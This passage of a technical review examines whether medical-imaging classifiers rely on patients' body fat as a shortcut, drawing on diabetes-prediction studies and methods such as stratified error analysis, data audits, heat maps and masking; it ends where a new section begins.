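In *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning*, Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues (2023) used a much larger set of ordinary chest X-rays. They developed their network on 271,065 X-rays from a medical group in the Chicago suburbs, and it had an AUROC of 0.84 when tested on 9,943 later patients.

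The researchers used two methods to find out what the network was responding to. In the first, they covered one small square of an X-ray at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. The squares that affected the prediction were in the central chest, lower neck, upper abdomen and armpits. In the second, they used another network to redraw an X-ray so that its diabetes score gradually rose. The fat in the middle of the chest changed most noticeably, along with fat in the upper abdomen and above the collarbones. The ribs and collarbones changed too, but the researchers don't know whether fat was obscuring the bones or age or diabetes had thinned them.

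These results point mainly to deep fat around the heart, not to the layer under the skin. Redrawing the image comes closer to testing whether a network uses fat than showing that the network encodes it, although several features changed at once here. Pyrros and colleagues also trained the same network to estimate BMI and age and to recognise morbid obesity, so it was bound to encode body size.

### Three questions for a network that may be weighing the patient

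Critics reply that a network is redundant if it has merely learned to estimate weight, which hospitals can already measure with a scale. Such a network would also miss lean people who are ill, the patients for whom a scan might be most useful. In *Data-Driven Abdominal Phenotypes of Type 2 Diabetes*, Remedios, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients with a BMI under 25. Of these, 132 had diabetes, and a rule that flagged only overweight patients would have missed all of them.

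Three questions help to decide whether the reply applies to a particular network:

1. Does its signal persist among patients who have about the same amount of fat?
2. Does it hold at other hospitals?
3. Does it add anything to BMI, age and sex?

A network that had learned only to detect obesity would do little better than chance on the first test. One that relied on how a particular hospital selected its patients would probably fail the second. The third test would identify a network that estimated body size accurately but gave the doctor no new information.

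### Patients of similar size

To address the first question, Remedios and colleagues used software to segment five abdominal organs, the skeletal muscle and the two kinds of fat on CT scans of 1,728 patients at one American medical centre. They took 88 measurements of size, shape and brightness from the segmented regions. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise diabetes. They trained it once on all the patients and once on each of the lean, overweight and obese groups (BMI under 25, 25 to under 30, and 30 or more).

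The average AUROC was 0.74 for everyone, 0.72 for the lean group, 0.74 for the overweight group and 0.72 for the obese group. If performance had depended mostly on differences in body size, it should have dropped sharply within groups of similarly sized patients, but it fell by at most 0.02.

Fatty muscle, which looks darker on CT, was the most important measurement in both the lean and the obese groups. More visceral and subcutaneous fat also pushed predictions towards diabetes. Most of the top 20 measurements in each group were still statistically significant when the researchers tested them one at a time, adjusting for age, sex and BMI. Among lean patients, a lower BMI made the model more likely to predict diabetes, the opposite of what a weight-based rule would do. The researchers suspect that these patients had lost muscle.

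These results have two limitations. The team trained a separate model for each group, which shows that scans contain useful information at every body size, but not that a single model trained on everyone would use it. The models also received age, sex and BMI as inputs, and the study reports no AUROC for a model without the scan. Age was one of the strongest predictors, so it may account for much of the 0.72.

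Pyrros and colleagues tested a single network on patients of different sizes. Among people aged 35 to 70, its AUROC was 0.89 for those with a BMI under 25 and 0.80 for those with a BMI of 25 or above. The 0.89 is based on only 79 people with diabetes, and a retrospective check on earlier patients gave 0.83 for the lean group. Even 0.83 is hard to explain if the network was only estimating weight.

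An AUROC well above 0.5 within a BMI band doesn't rule out every shortcut. Patients in the same band still differ in where they carry their fat and in age. In the 2022 test group, patients with well-controlled diabetes averaged 67 years old, compared with 52 for those without diabetes. A network that estimated age well could classify lean patients quite well without detecting any sign of diabetes.

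### Other hospitals

When Pyrros and colleagues tested their network at Emory, a hospital in another part of the country, its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, tested it again on 39,908 patients at an academic medical centre in Chicago and got 0.79. This second test was demanding in one respect, because 53% of the patients were Black and 23% Latino, while about three quarters of the patients in the original data were white. Pyrros was on the team, however, so the test was not fully independent.

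Because the drop is modest, one medical group's habits are unlikely to explain the result. The drop is weaker evidence about whether the network detects diabetes or only a risk factor for it. The MRI, abdominal CT and lymphedema studies each used patients from a single centre, so the second question is still open for them.

### Beyond BMI, age and sex

Lagari and colleagues also answer the third question most directly. They compared predictions from the X-ray with predictions from facts a clinic would normally have on file. "Demographics" in the table means age, sex, race and a measure of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is.

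| Information used | AUROC for existing diabetes | AUROC for diabetes within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| X-ray score for morbid obesity | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Demographics | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Demographics and BMI | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| X-ray score for diabetes | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Demographics, BMI and X-ray score for diabetes | 0.81 | 0.70 |

BMI is a weak predictor here, so a network that had learned only to estimate it could not have reached an AUROC of 0.79. The obesity score in the second row supports the same conclusion. It came from the same set of previously developed X-ray models as the diabetes score, and it predicted diabetes only slightly better than BMI did. Adding the diabetes score to demographics and BMI raised the AUROC for existing diabetes from 0.77 to 0.81, a statistically significant gain. Similarly, in the original study, the X-ray network reached 0.84, compared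 with 0.79 for a model that used BMI, demographics and preferred language.

The improvement is real but limited, and it is smaller for people who did not yet have diabetes, perhaps because the X-ray shows changes that accompany the disease as well as the build that precedes it. Lagari and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including that the patients they followed were younger than those in the original study and that an X-ray may become less informative over time.

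Fat can also add information about a disease in a different organ. *An Integrated Nomogram Combining Deep Learning and Radiomics for Predicting Malignancy* (Miao, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,098 patients who had surgery to remove a small lump in the lung at three hospitals in Harbin, China. The researchers built a model to predict whether each lump was cancerous. It used the lump, its surroundings, clinical facts, and the fat's texture and other features in a CT slice above the aortic arch, high in the chest. Including the fat widened the average gap between the predicted probabilities for cancerous and benign lumps by about 14 percentage points. BMI was not among the clinical facts that distinguished patients with cancerous lumps from those with benign ones.

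The full model's AUROC was 0.95 and 0.96 at the two hospitals that supplied no training data. Miao and colleagues suggest that inflamed fat helps cancers develop and spread, but they did not test this explanation. They measured fat inside the chest, so even this result offers little support for a network that relies on subcutaneous fat.

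## Finding the shortcut in the data and the errors

To find out whether a classifier uses fat, a developer needs to know how much fat each test patient has and how the classifier's answers vary with it. A good overall score doesn't show this. Researchers developed most of the methods below for other attributes, such as age or the position of the X-ray machine, so their results show how well the methods work but not how often classifiers rely on fat.

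### Sorting the errors by fat

The developer starts by measuring fat in every test patient. BMI is the easiest measure because many hospitals record height and weight, but on CT, segmentation software can measure the area of subcutaneous fat instead. Patients whose BMI is missing may differ from the others, so the developer should check the error rate among them too.

The next step is to list the false positives (healthy patients the classifier flagged) and the false negatives (diseased patients it missed). Because other comparisons can mislead, fat in the false positives should be compared with fat in the healthy patients the classifier cleared, and fat in the false negatives with fat in the diseased patients it caught.

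The first invented hospital, where the disease affects 400 of the 500 obese patients and 100 of the 500 lean ones, shows why. The rule that labels every obese patient diseased makes 200 errors. Among the 500 healthy patients, the 100 obese ones are false positives and the 400 lean ones are correctly cleared. Among the 500 diseased patients, the 100 lean ones are false negatives and the 400 obese ones are correctly detected.

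Suppose another classifier ignores fat and is right about 80% of diseased patients and 80% of healthy ones, whatever their size. It misses 100 diseased patients, 80 of whom are obese. But 80% of the diseased patients it catches are obese too, so their size made no difference. A developer who counted only the missed patients might wrongly conclude that the classifier has trouble with large patients.

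The developer then computes sensitivity, specificity and AUROC within each stratum, meaning each group of patients with a similar amount of fat. For the rule that uses only fat, the results are:

| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Obese | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Lean | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |

The AUROC within each group is 0.5 because the rule gives every patient in the group the same score. The classifier that ignores fat would have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in every row.

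Most real classifiers would fall somewhere between these two. The AUROC within a stratum measures how well a classifier separates diseased from healthy patients of similar size. Sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold can show whether fat shifts the scores. If fat raises the scores, sensitivity will be higher and specificity lower among obese patients. A developer needs both kinds of result, because a classifier that recognised the disease well but added a fixed amount to every obese patient's score would have the same AUROC within each group as it would without the added amount.

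A shift in the scores does not prove that fat is a false cue. If obesity raises the risk of the disease, a classifier that weights it correctly will have the same pattern of errors.

Wide strata can also hide some of a classifier's reliance on fat. An "obese" group might include BMIs from 30 to 50, so a classifier could still use fat to rank the patients in it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, avoided strata when they studied age. They fitted one curve for sensitivity against age and another for the false positive rate. A developer could fit the same kind of curves against fat area. These would detect a steady rise or fall, but could miss a classifier that did badly on both very thin and very large patients.

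### Pairing patients with and against the correlation

In the first invented hospital, 64% of the patient pairs used to calculate the AUROC consist of a diseased obese patient and a healthy lean one, and a classifier can rank them correctly by responding to fat alone. Only 4% consist of a diseased lean patient and a healthy obese one, where responding to fat gives the wrong ranking, so these pairs have little effect on the overall AUROC.

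*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) describes a test that compares two AUROCs, one computed from the pairs that agree with the correlation in the data and the other from the pairs that go against it. If a classifier ignores the attribute, the difference between the two should be about zero.

The table applies the test to three invented classifiers in the first hospital. For the classifier that uses both fat and disease, the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Disease raises the average score by one standard deviation, and obesity raises it by half a standard deviation.

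| Pairs compared | Share of pairs | Uses only fat | Uses fat and disease | Ignores fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased obese, healthy lean | 64% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Both obese or both lean | 32% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Diseased lean, healthy obese | 4% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gap | | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The three overall AUROCs are almost the same, and the classifier that partly relies on fat has the highest. The gaps are very different.

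Huang and colleagues tried the test on a classifier for 14 findings in chest X-rays, trained on a public collection of 112,120 images. They suspected that it relied on view position, which is whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back. Staff often take front-to-back films at the bedside of sicker patients, and these films magnify the heart. The AUROC was 0.881 for pairs that agreed with the correlation and 0.656 for pairs that went against it, a gap of 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242). This was well above 0.05, the minimum gap the researchers had decided beforehand to count as reliance.

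The gap for film rotation was 0.046, just under the threshold. Rotation leaves black corners on a film, which the researchers filled in to see whether the classifier was responding to them. The gap barely changed, at 0.051, so it must have come from something else about those films. Similarly, a large gap for fat would show that the classifier's ranking depends on fat or on something that accompanies it, and it would take another experiment to tell which.

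Huang and colleagues did not test fat, but their method handles continuous attributes by comparing the quarter of patients with the highest values to the quarter with the lowest. For a heart-failure classifier, the pairs that agree with the correlation would be heart-failure patients with a lot of subcutaneous fat and healthy patients with little. The opposing pairs would be heart-failure patients with little fat and healthy patients with a lot. Both of these groups would be small in a hospital where obesity and heart failure usually occur together.

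The gap can also overstate how much a classifier relies on the attribute. If the obese patients in a collection have more advanced heart failure than the lean ones, their disease will be easier to see. The pairs that agree with the correlation will then be easier to rank, even for a classifier that ignores fat.

### Screening the data before training

A developer can look for likely shortcuts before training a classifier. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) present G-AUDIT, a method that gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

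They define utility as mutual information:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here Y is the label, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the first invented hospital, half the patients have the disease, so the uncertainty about a patient's label is 1 bit. Learning whether the patient is obese reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the utility of obesity is 0.28 bits. In the second, half of each group has the disease, so the utility is zero. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance, so its figures would differ somewhat.

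To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image and calculate how much information its predictions give about the true values. When the disease changes the image, they measure detectability separately in patients with and without the disease. Otherwise, the network could partly predict obesity from signs of heart failure.

Drenkow and colleagues ran G-AUDIT on 25,331 images of skin lesions used to train cancer classifiers. The year of the image and its original height and width ranked highest, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities between 0.86 and 0.89. Image size probably stood in for the camera or the clinic. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.11. Skin colour was easier to detect, at 0.42, but its utility was zero, so it would not have helped a network on its own.

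The researchers also estimated how much harm an attribute could do. They added an artificial mark to the images that was as informative about the label as the real attribute, trained a classifier, and then reversed the link between mark and label in the test images. For the highest-ranking attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and the link reversed completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier, image-only version of the method, reports reliably finding artificial cues that were almost invisible.

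Fat was not among the attributes in the skin study. Judging by the earlier results, its detectability would probably be high on chest X-rays and close to zero on ultrasound images of the cervix.

Fat could rank highly without being a shortcut. In scans of lymphedema, subcutaneous fat would score well on both measures because it is the diseased tissue. Drenkow and colleagues accept that someone who understands the disease has to judge whether a feature is a shortcut. An audit of the data also cannot predict how a network will use the data. Mathias Unberath, the project's senior researcher, says in ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* that developers have little control over which features a model ends up using.

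### Separating encoding from use

After training, a developer can check whether the network encodes fat by freezing it and training a new last layer to predict BMI from its internal features. Even if this works, the network may not use the information. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, the Copenhagen ultrasound study, proposes testing this by comparing the weights that turn the internal features into a diagnosis with the weights that turn the same features into a prediction of the attribute. The researchers measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

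They tested this on a network that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Its features predicted the scanner model with an AUROC of 0.91. However, the weights for scanner and for body part were almost unrelated, so the network encoded the scanner but apparently didn't use it. The researchers then chose training images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner. This made the two sets of weights more similar, most clearly in a network trained to predict both scanner and body part. The original network's features predicted BMI much less well, with an AUROC of 0.64.

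High similarity does not show the direction of the dependence. The network might be using the scanner to identify the body part, or the body part might help to predict the scanner. The measure is also meaningless when the network barely encodes the attribute. In the network for predicting premature birth, the weights for birth weight closely matched those for the diagnosis, but birth weight was hard to recover from the features. The same problem would apply to BMI, which that network encodes even more weakly.

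Brown and colleagues go further by changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute. Their method, ShorT, adds a second output that predicts the patient's age while the network learns to diagnose pleural effusion from chest X-rays. The training signal from this output can push the shared layers to encode age more strongly or, with its sign reversed, more weakly. The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, and measured how well age could be recovered from each network and how steeply its error rates changed with age. They conclude that age is acting as a shortcut if error rates change more steeply with age in the networks that encode age more strongly.

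In the original data, patients with an effusion were only about three years older on average than those without. The rank correlation between the error in recovering age and the unevenness of the diagnoses was −0.22. A smaller error means stronger encoding of age, so diagnoses tended to be more uneven when age was more strongly encoded. When the researchers removed some patients to widen the age difference to about 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

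Their data also show that encoding reveals little by itself. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which age could be recovered about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. But error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the widened age difference.

ShorT can also find uneven errors without finding a shortcut. In photographs of skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The networks encoded age strongly and were less likely to recognise acne in older people. But changing the encoding had no statistically significant effect on this unevenness, so the researchers looked to other explanations, such as acne looking different in older skin. The contrast with the X-rays is not clear-cut, because the correlation for acne was −0.18, not much weaker than the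 −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays. A low p-value in ShorT shows that an effect exists, but Brown and colleagues say the method does not measure its size.

The ShorT study tested age and race, not fat. To adapt ShorT, a developer would replace age with BMI or fat area, and would need that measurement for both the training and test patients. The developer would also have to train many versions of the network, which a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't do.

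### When BMI was a suspect

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could recognise a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, although radiologists can't. Because average build differs between racial groups, researchers tested whether the networks were inferring race from body size, and found that body size didn't explain the result.

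The researchers first tried to predict race from BMI alone. In one large collection, a simple statistical model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUROC of 0.55. They then divided the patients in another collection into four BMI groups and trained and tested networks within each, which gave AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.98. In a third collection, they tested a network trained on all patients separately in four BMI groups, and the AUROCs were 0.92 to 0.99. BMI contained little information about race, and the networks did well among patients of similar BMI, so BMI can't explain most of their performance. The published version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describes the same two steps for other suspected confounders.

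Tests of the other possible explanations gave similar results. Disease labels alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.61, and the networks still reached 0.93 or 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that several weak cues together might explain more than any one alone.

Fat could still be a shortcut even if BMI is ruled out, because two people with the same BMI can carry fat in different places. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, found that the heat maps of networks trained to recognise race were brightest outside the heart, including over subcutaneous fat. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images. Fat is therefore a possible shortcut in MRI, but the heat maps also highlighted image artefacts, and neither result isolates the effect of fat.

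In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos and examined the effect of varying the confounders. As the title suggests, they think confounders account for part of such networks' apparent ability to recognise these traits.

### When a model for cirrhosis was detecting fluid

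Matching patients is a second test that would work for fat, and it has been used outside medical imaging. *Development of the AI-Cirrhosis-ECG Score* describes a network that detects cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The network's AUROC was 0.908, and it performed about as well after the researchers matched patients for other illnesses.

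*Non-Causal Inference*, an essay by a member of another research group, suggests how a heart test could detect cirrhosis of the liver. Advanced cirrhosis often causes ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and the fluid weakens the heart's electrical signal at the skin. The group's own cirrhosis model did much worse in patients without ascites. A model the group trained to detect ascites identified patients with cirrhosis at least as well as the cirrhosis model did. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

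Ascites is a result of cirrhosis, so it is real evidence of the disease and not a shortcut in the strict sense. But a doctor can often see it just by looking at the patient. A model that depends on it adds little when the disease is advanced and may miss the early cases that screening is meant to find.

Other work suggests that ascites isn't the whole explanation. *Electrocardiogram-based diagnosis of liver diseases* (2024) reports AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.88 in two collections for alcoholic cirrhosis without ascites. But those models also used age and sex, and age was the most important predictor. The higher figure comes from only 93 patients with the condition, and the diagnoses came from billing codes. Mayo Clinic has since reported that an ECG model doubled diagnoses of advanced chronic liver disease among patients without symptoms, which would be hard to achieve by detecting obvious fluid.

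To apply the group's second test to fat, a developer would train one network to recognise obesity and another to recognise heart failure, then use both to predict heart failure. If the obesity network did just as well, there would be little reason to believe that the other had learned anything about the heart. The diabetes research described earlier includes a similar comparison, in which the X-ray score for morbid obesity did much worse than the score designed for diabetes.

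### Other causes of the same errors

Because fat can make a scan harder to read, a classifier's errors may vary with body size even if it never uses fat as a cue. The pattern of errors sometimes shows whether the cause is a shortcut or poor images. If the disease is more common in obese patients in the training data, a shortcut should raise sensitivity and lower specificity in obese patients. Poor images should lower the AUROC in obese patients but not in lean ones.

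But the two patterns can coincide. Hip fractures are more common in thin people, so a network that used fat as a shortcut would miss fractures in obese patients, but it could also miss them because the scans don't show the bone clearly. To investigate, researchers can add noise to the scans of lean patients until they are as poor as those of obese patients. If the classifier then misses as many fractures in the lean group, image quality alone could explain the misses in obese patients.

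Wrong labels can have a similar effect. If doctors miss more disease in obese patients, a classifier that correctly finds it will appear to produce false positives. A developer can check this by asking experts to review the disputed scans or using a better test for the disease.

Patients in the same BMI band still differ in how much fat they have. As with the diabetes networks, a classifier could reach an AUROC above 0.5 within a band by responding to those differences. Measuring fat area on CT would reduce this problem, although segmentation software also makes mistakes, and may make more in very large patients.

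Age and sex are harder to deal with because both are related to fat and networks can recognise both. Women usually have more subcutaneous fat than men of the same BMI, so a classifier whose errors vary with fat may be responding to sex instead. One remedy is to compare patients who are alike in fat, age and sex, but the groups quickly become too small. Four bands of BMI, three of age and two sexes make 24 groups. A test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, would have about four diseased patients in each. A regression of the classifier's score on fat, age and sex needs fewer patients, but its results depend on assumptions about how the three combine.

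Even a simple division of test patients by fat and disease can leave very few in the most important groups. If a classifier catches 8 of 10 lean patients with heart failure, its sensitivity in that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. With 100 patients and the same sensitivity, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. The stronger the link between fat and disease, the fewer lean diseased and obese healthy patients a hospital will have, so a developer may need to collect extra test patients from these groups.

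Combining several methods gives some protection against false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 methods for finding shortcuts in a network's internal features. Three of them flagged shortcuts in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated these false alarms, but only five detected the weakest shortcut in the experiment, so this rule would have missed it. All 12 methods examine features the network has already computed, so testing whether fat itself changes the diagnosis requires altering or covering the fat in the image.

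## What heat maps and masking can show

Altering the fat in a scan takes work, so developers often start with a heat map, which colours the regions thought to have most influenced a prediction. If the brightest colours lie over the body wall when the diagnosis concerns the heart, developers have reason to suspect a shortcut. The strength of that evidence depends on how the software made the map.

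### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

One common method comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers, which are high where the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

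1. It calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly.
2. It averages these effects over the grid, which gives each feature map a single weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It stretches the grid to the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells, and lays it over the scan as colour.

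The third step is a short formula, in which A is the value of a feature map at a cell and w is that map's weight:

heat at a cell = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose a heart-failure network has one feature map for a wide heart, with a weight of 0.6, and another for thick soft tissue, with a weight of 0.3. A cell over the heart with a value of 2 on the first map and 0 on the second gets a heat of 1.2. A cell at the side of the chest with values of 0 and 3 gets 0.9, so the heat map highlights both places.

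The heat map's coarse grid is the main problem for locating a thin layer of fat. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had 14 by 14 grids, so on a chest X-ray 42 cm wide, each cell would be 3 cm across. A 2 cm layer of fat would share its cells with muscle, rib and perhaps the edge of the lung, and blending between cells would spread the colour further. Each cell's value also depends on an area of the image wider than the cell, so a bright cell over the lung may be partly due to the fat beside it.

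Replacing negative totals with zero removes from the map any region that lowered the score. If a lean patient's thin layer of fat made the network less likely to diagnose heart failure, the layer would stay dark. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the effects to highlight these regions, but a developer has to think to run it.

### The case for a quick look

Grad-CAM needs no retraining and no measurements of fat, and it takes about as long as running the network once or twice. Its developers tested it on a network that distinguished photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses with 82% accuracy on test images. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair, and the team found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images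 the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

The doctors and nurses were an easy case. Anyone can recognise a face, and the network's errors, such as classifying female doctors as nurses, supported the same explanation as the maps. The same approach may be harder with fat, where a developer would have to notice the bright body wall, check the training data for a skew, and collect more images of lean patients with heart failure.

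The same paper compared Grad-CAM with a slower test that covers patches of the image and records how the score changes. Across 2,510 photographs, the two methods' rankings of regions had an average correlation of only 0.25. Alternatives to Grad-CAM agreed less with the covering test, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.22. Heat maps therefore only roughly indicate how covering part of an image would change the score.

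### Heat maps in dense and fatty breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) checked heat maps against cancers that radiologists had outlined on 1,345 mammograms from 751 patients. It covered three networks and three heat-map methods: Grad-CAM; integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel as a black image gradually turns into the mammogram; and occlusion, which blurs one small window at a time. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue and less fat than other breasts, so the study shows how body composition can affect a heat map. It did not test whether the networks used fat.

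The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of non-dense ones. Much of the difference arose because the maps located calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) less well than solid lumps, and calcifications made up 59% of the cancers in dense breasts, compared with 32% in non-dense ones. Jaheen adjusted for this and other differences, such as cancer and breast size.

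| Method | Fewer hits per 100 cancers in dense breasts | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| Occlusion | 12.7 | 6.8 |

None of the adjusted differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A second measure compared the heat per pixel inside and outside the cancer. On that measure, the gap for occlusion remained significant in the main analysis, but most of it came from one of the three networks.

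A heat map that misses the cancer may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the network relied on something else. Jaheen filled in each cancer with the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the network's score with the average fall after filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, even after an exploratory adjustment for the kind of case. Some of the maps that missed the cancer were therefore probably accurate, but this could not be determined from the maps alone. A map can also mark the cancer when the network relies on another region.

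A thick layer of fat covers more of the image than a thin one, so even a uniform heat map would put more of its heat on the fat of obese patients. Before comparing patients, a developer should divide the heat on the fat by the fat's area, as Jaheen did for the cancers in the audit, and check whether the groups have the same kinds of disease.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a false cue and then examined whether explanations revealed it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched.

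The study tested four types of heat map, but not Grad-CAM. All four could find the tag when the researchers knew to look for it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, similarity averaged 0.65 to 0.81. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 when a tag was present. A conspicuous object can attract heat whether or not the network uses it, so a thick band of fat may do the same, since it appears as a fairly conspicuous pale strip at the edge of a chest X-ray.

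None of the four types reliably revealed the blurred background. In some respects fat is more like the blur than the tag, because it covers much of the image and changes the noise and contrast of the organs behind it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. The median rating for networks that relied on a false cue was 4 among people who saw only the predictions. It was 3 among people who also saw heat maps, which made them more cautious but didn't lead them to the fault. Adding a warning about possible false cues did not lower the rating further. The only group to reject the faulty networks, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names.

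*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for how well any type of explanation reveals an unknown shortcut, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some types may be effective. The disagreement matters less for fat, because a developer reading this report already knows to suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend making maps of images that contain the suspected cue, for the diagnosis that the cue would favour. For fat, this means making heart-failure maps of images from obese patients.

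### Where a fat cue appears on the map

Even then, the heat may not be where the developer expects. Alipour and colleagues made heat maps for their network that estimates subcutaneous fat from chest X-rays. The maps highlighted the sides of the trunk, but also the area above the breastbone and the mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. If a heart-failure network used the same features to judge a patient's size, part of its heat map would lie over the heart, and a doctor might find that reassuring.

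Heat on the body wall is ambiguous too. In the lymphedema study, the maps marked the diseased fat in both correct and incorrect predictions. A heat map shows only location, so it can't distinguish whether the network is responding to the thickness of the fat, fluid in it, the outline of the body or a wire on the skin. Separating these requires changing one of them and checking whether the prediction changes.

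### Covering the fat or the organ

The simplest masking test is to blank out the fat. If the heart-failure score drops, the network may have been using the fat. The opposite test is to blank out the heart and lungs. If the network can still distinguish patients with and without heart failure, it must be using something else in the image.

In their diabetes study, Pyrros and colleagues covered squares 15 pixels wide on images 384 pixels wide, or about 4% of the width. Covering one small square works well for finding a compact cue, but it leaves plenty of fat elsewhere from which a network can estimate the patient's size. The score may hardly change for any single square even if the network relies heavily on fat, so a test for fat should cover all of it at once.

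A mask can remove the subcutaneous fat from a CT image, but on an ordinary chest X-ray it can remove only the fat at the sides, not the fat that overlaps the lungs. A mask that follows the edge of the fat also leaves the outline of the body visible. In *Silhouette images enable estimation of body fat distribution and associated cardiometabolic risk*, a network given only front and side silhouettes of 40,032 people explained 93% of the variation in their subcutaneous abdominal fat. A classifier could therefore still use the outline to estimate fat after every fat pixel had been masked.

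Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, carried out the opposite test on 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection. They trained networks on the full images to recognise five conditions, including pleural effusion, and then tested them on images with parts blacked out. The AUROCs for effusion were:

| Part of the image left visible | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
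| Only the lungs, cut out along their edges | 0.47 |
| Only a rectangle containing the lungs | 0.91 |

The networks did far better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. A radiology resident who examined a sample of the images found only 2 of 35 cases when the lungs were missing, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were evidently using signs that a doctor would not.

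Body fat is one possible shortcut, because the fat at the sides of the chest remained in the images without lungs. The heart, the abdomen, medical devices and the corners of the film also remained, and the study did not test fat separately. The heat maps highlighted pacemakers in some images and the edges of the picture in others. The good result for the rectangle suggests that much of the useful information lay between the lungs or just outside their edges. Some of that information could have been real evidence of effusion, since fluid can hide the lower edge of a lung and the mask may have cut that edge off.

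Sourget and colleagues also trained separate networks on each kind of masked image. When training and test images had the same mask, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even when the mask hid the lungs and everything else in the rectangle around them. On full X-rays from another collection, the networks trained without that rectangle had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.72 for those trained on full images. This fits the idea that the cues outside the lungs were specific to the first collection, although the networks trained on masked images had also not been trained on any unmasked ones.

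The same study showed that networks can use the outline of a mask as a shortcut. In 1,345 photographs of the eye, the researchers tested networks for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUROC of 0.78, which seemed to show that they had learned relevant features. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. A mask cut to the exact thickness of a patient's fat would also reveal that thickness.

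### Why a blank can disturb a network

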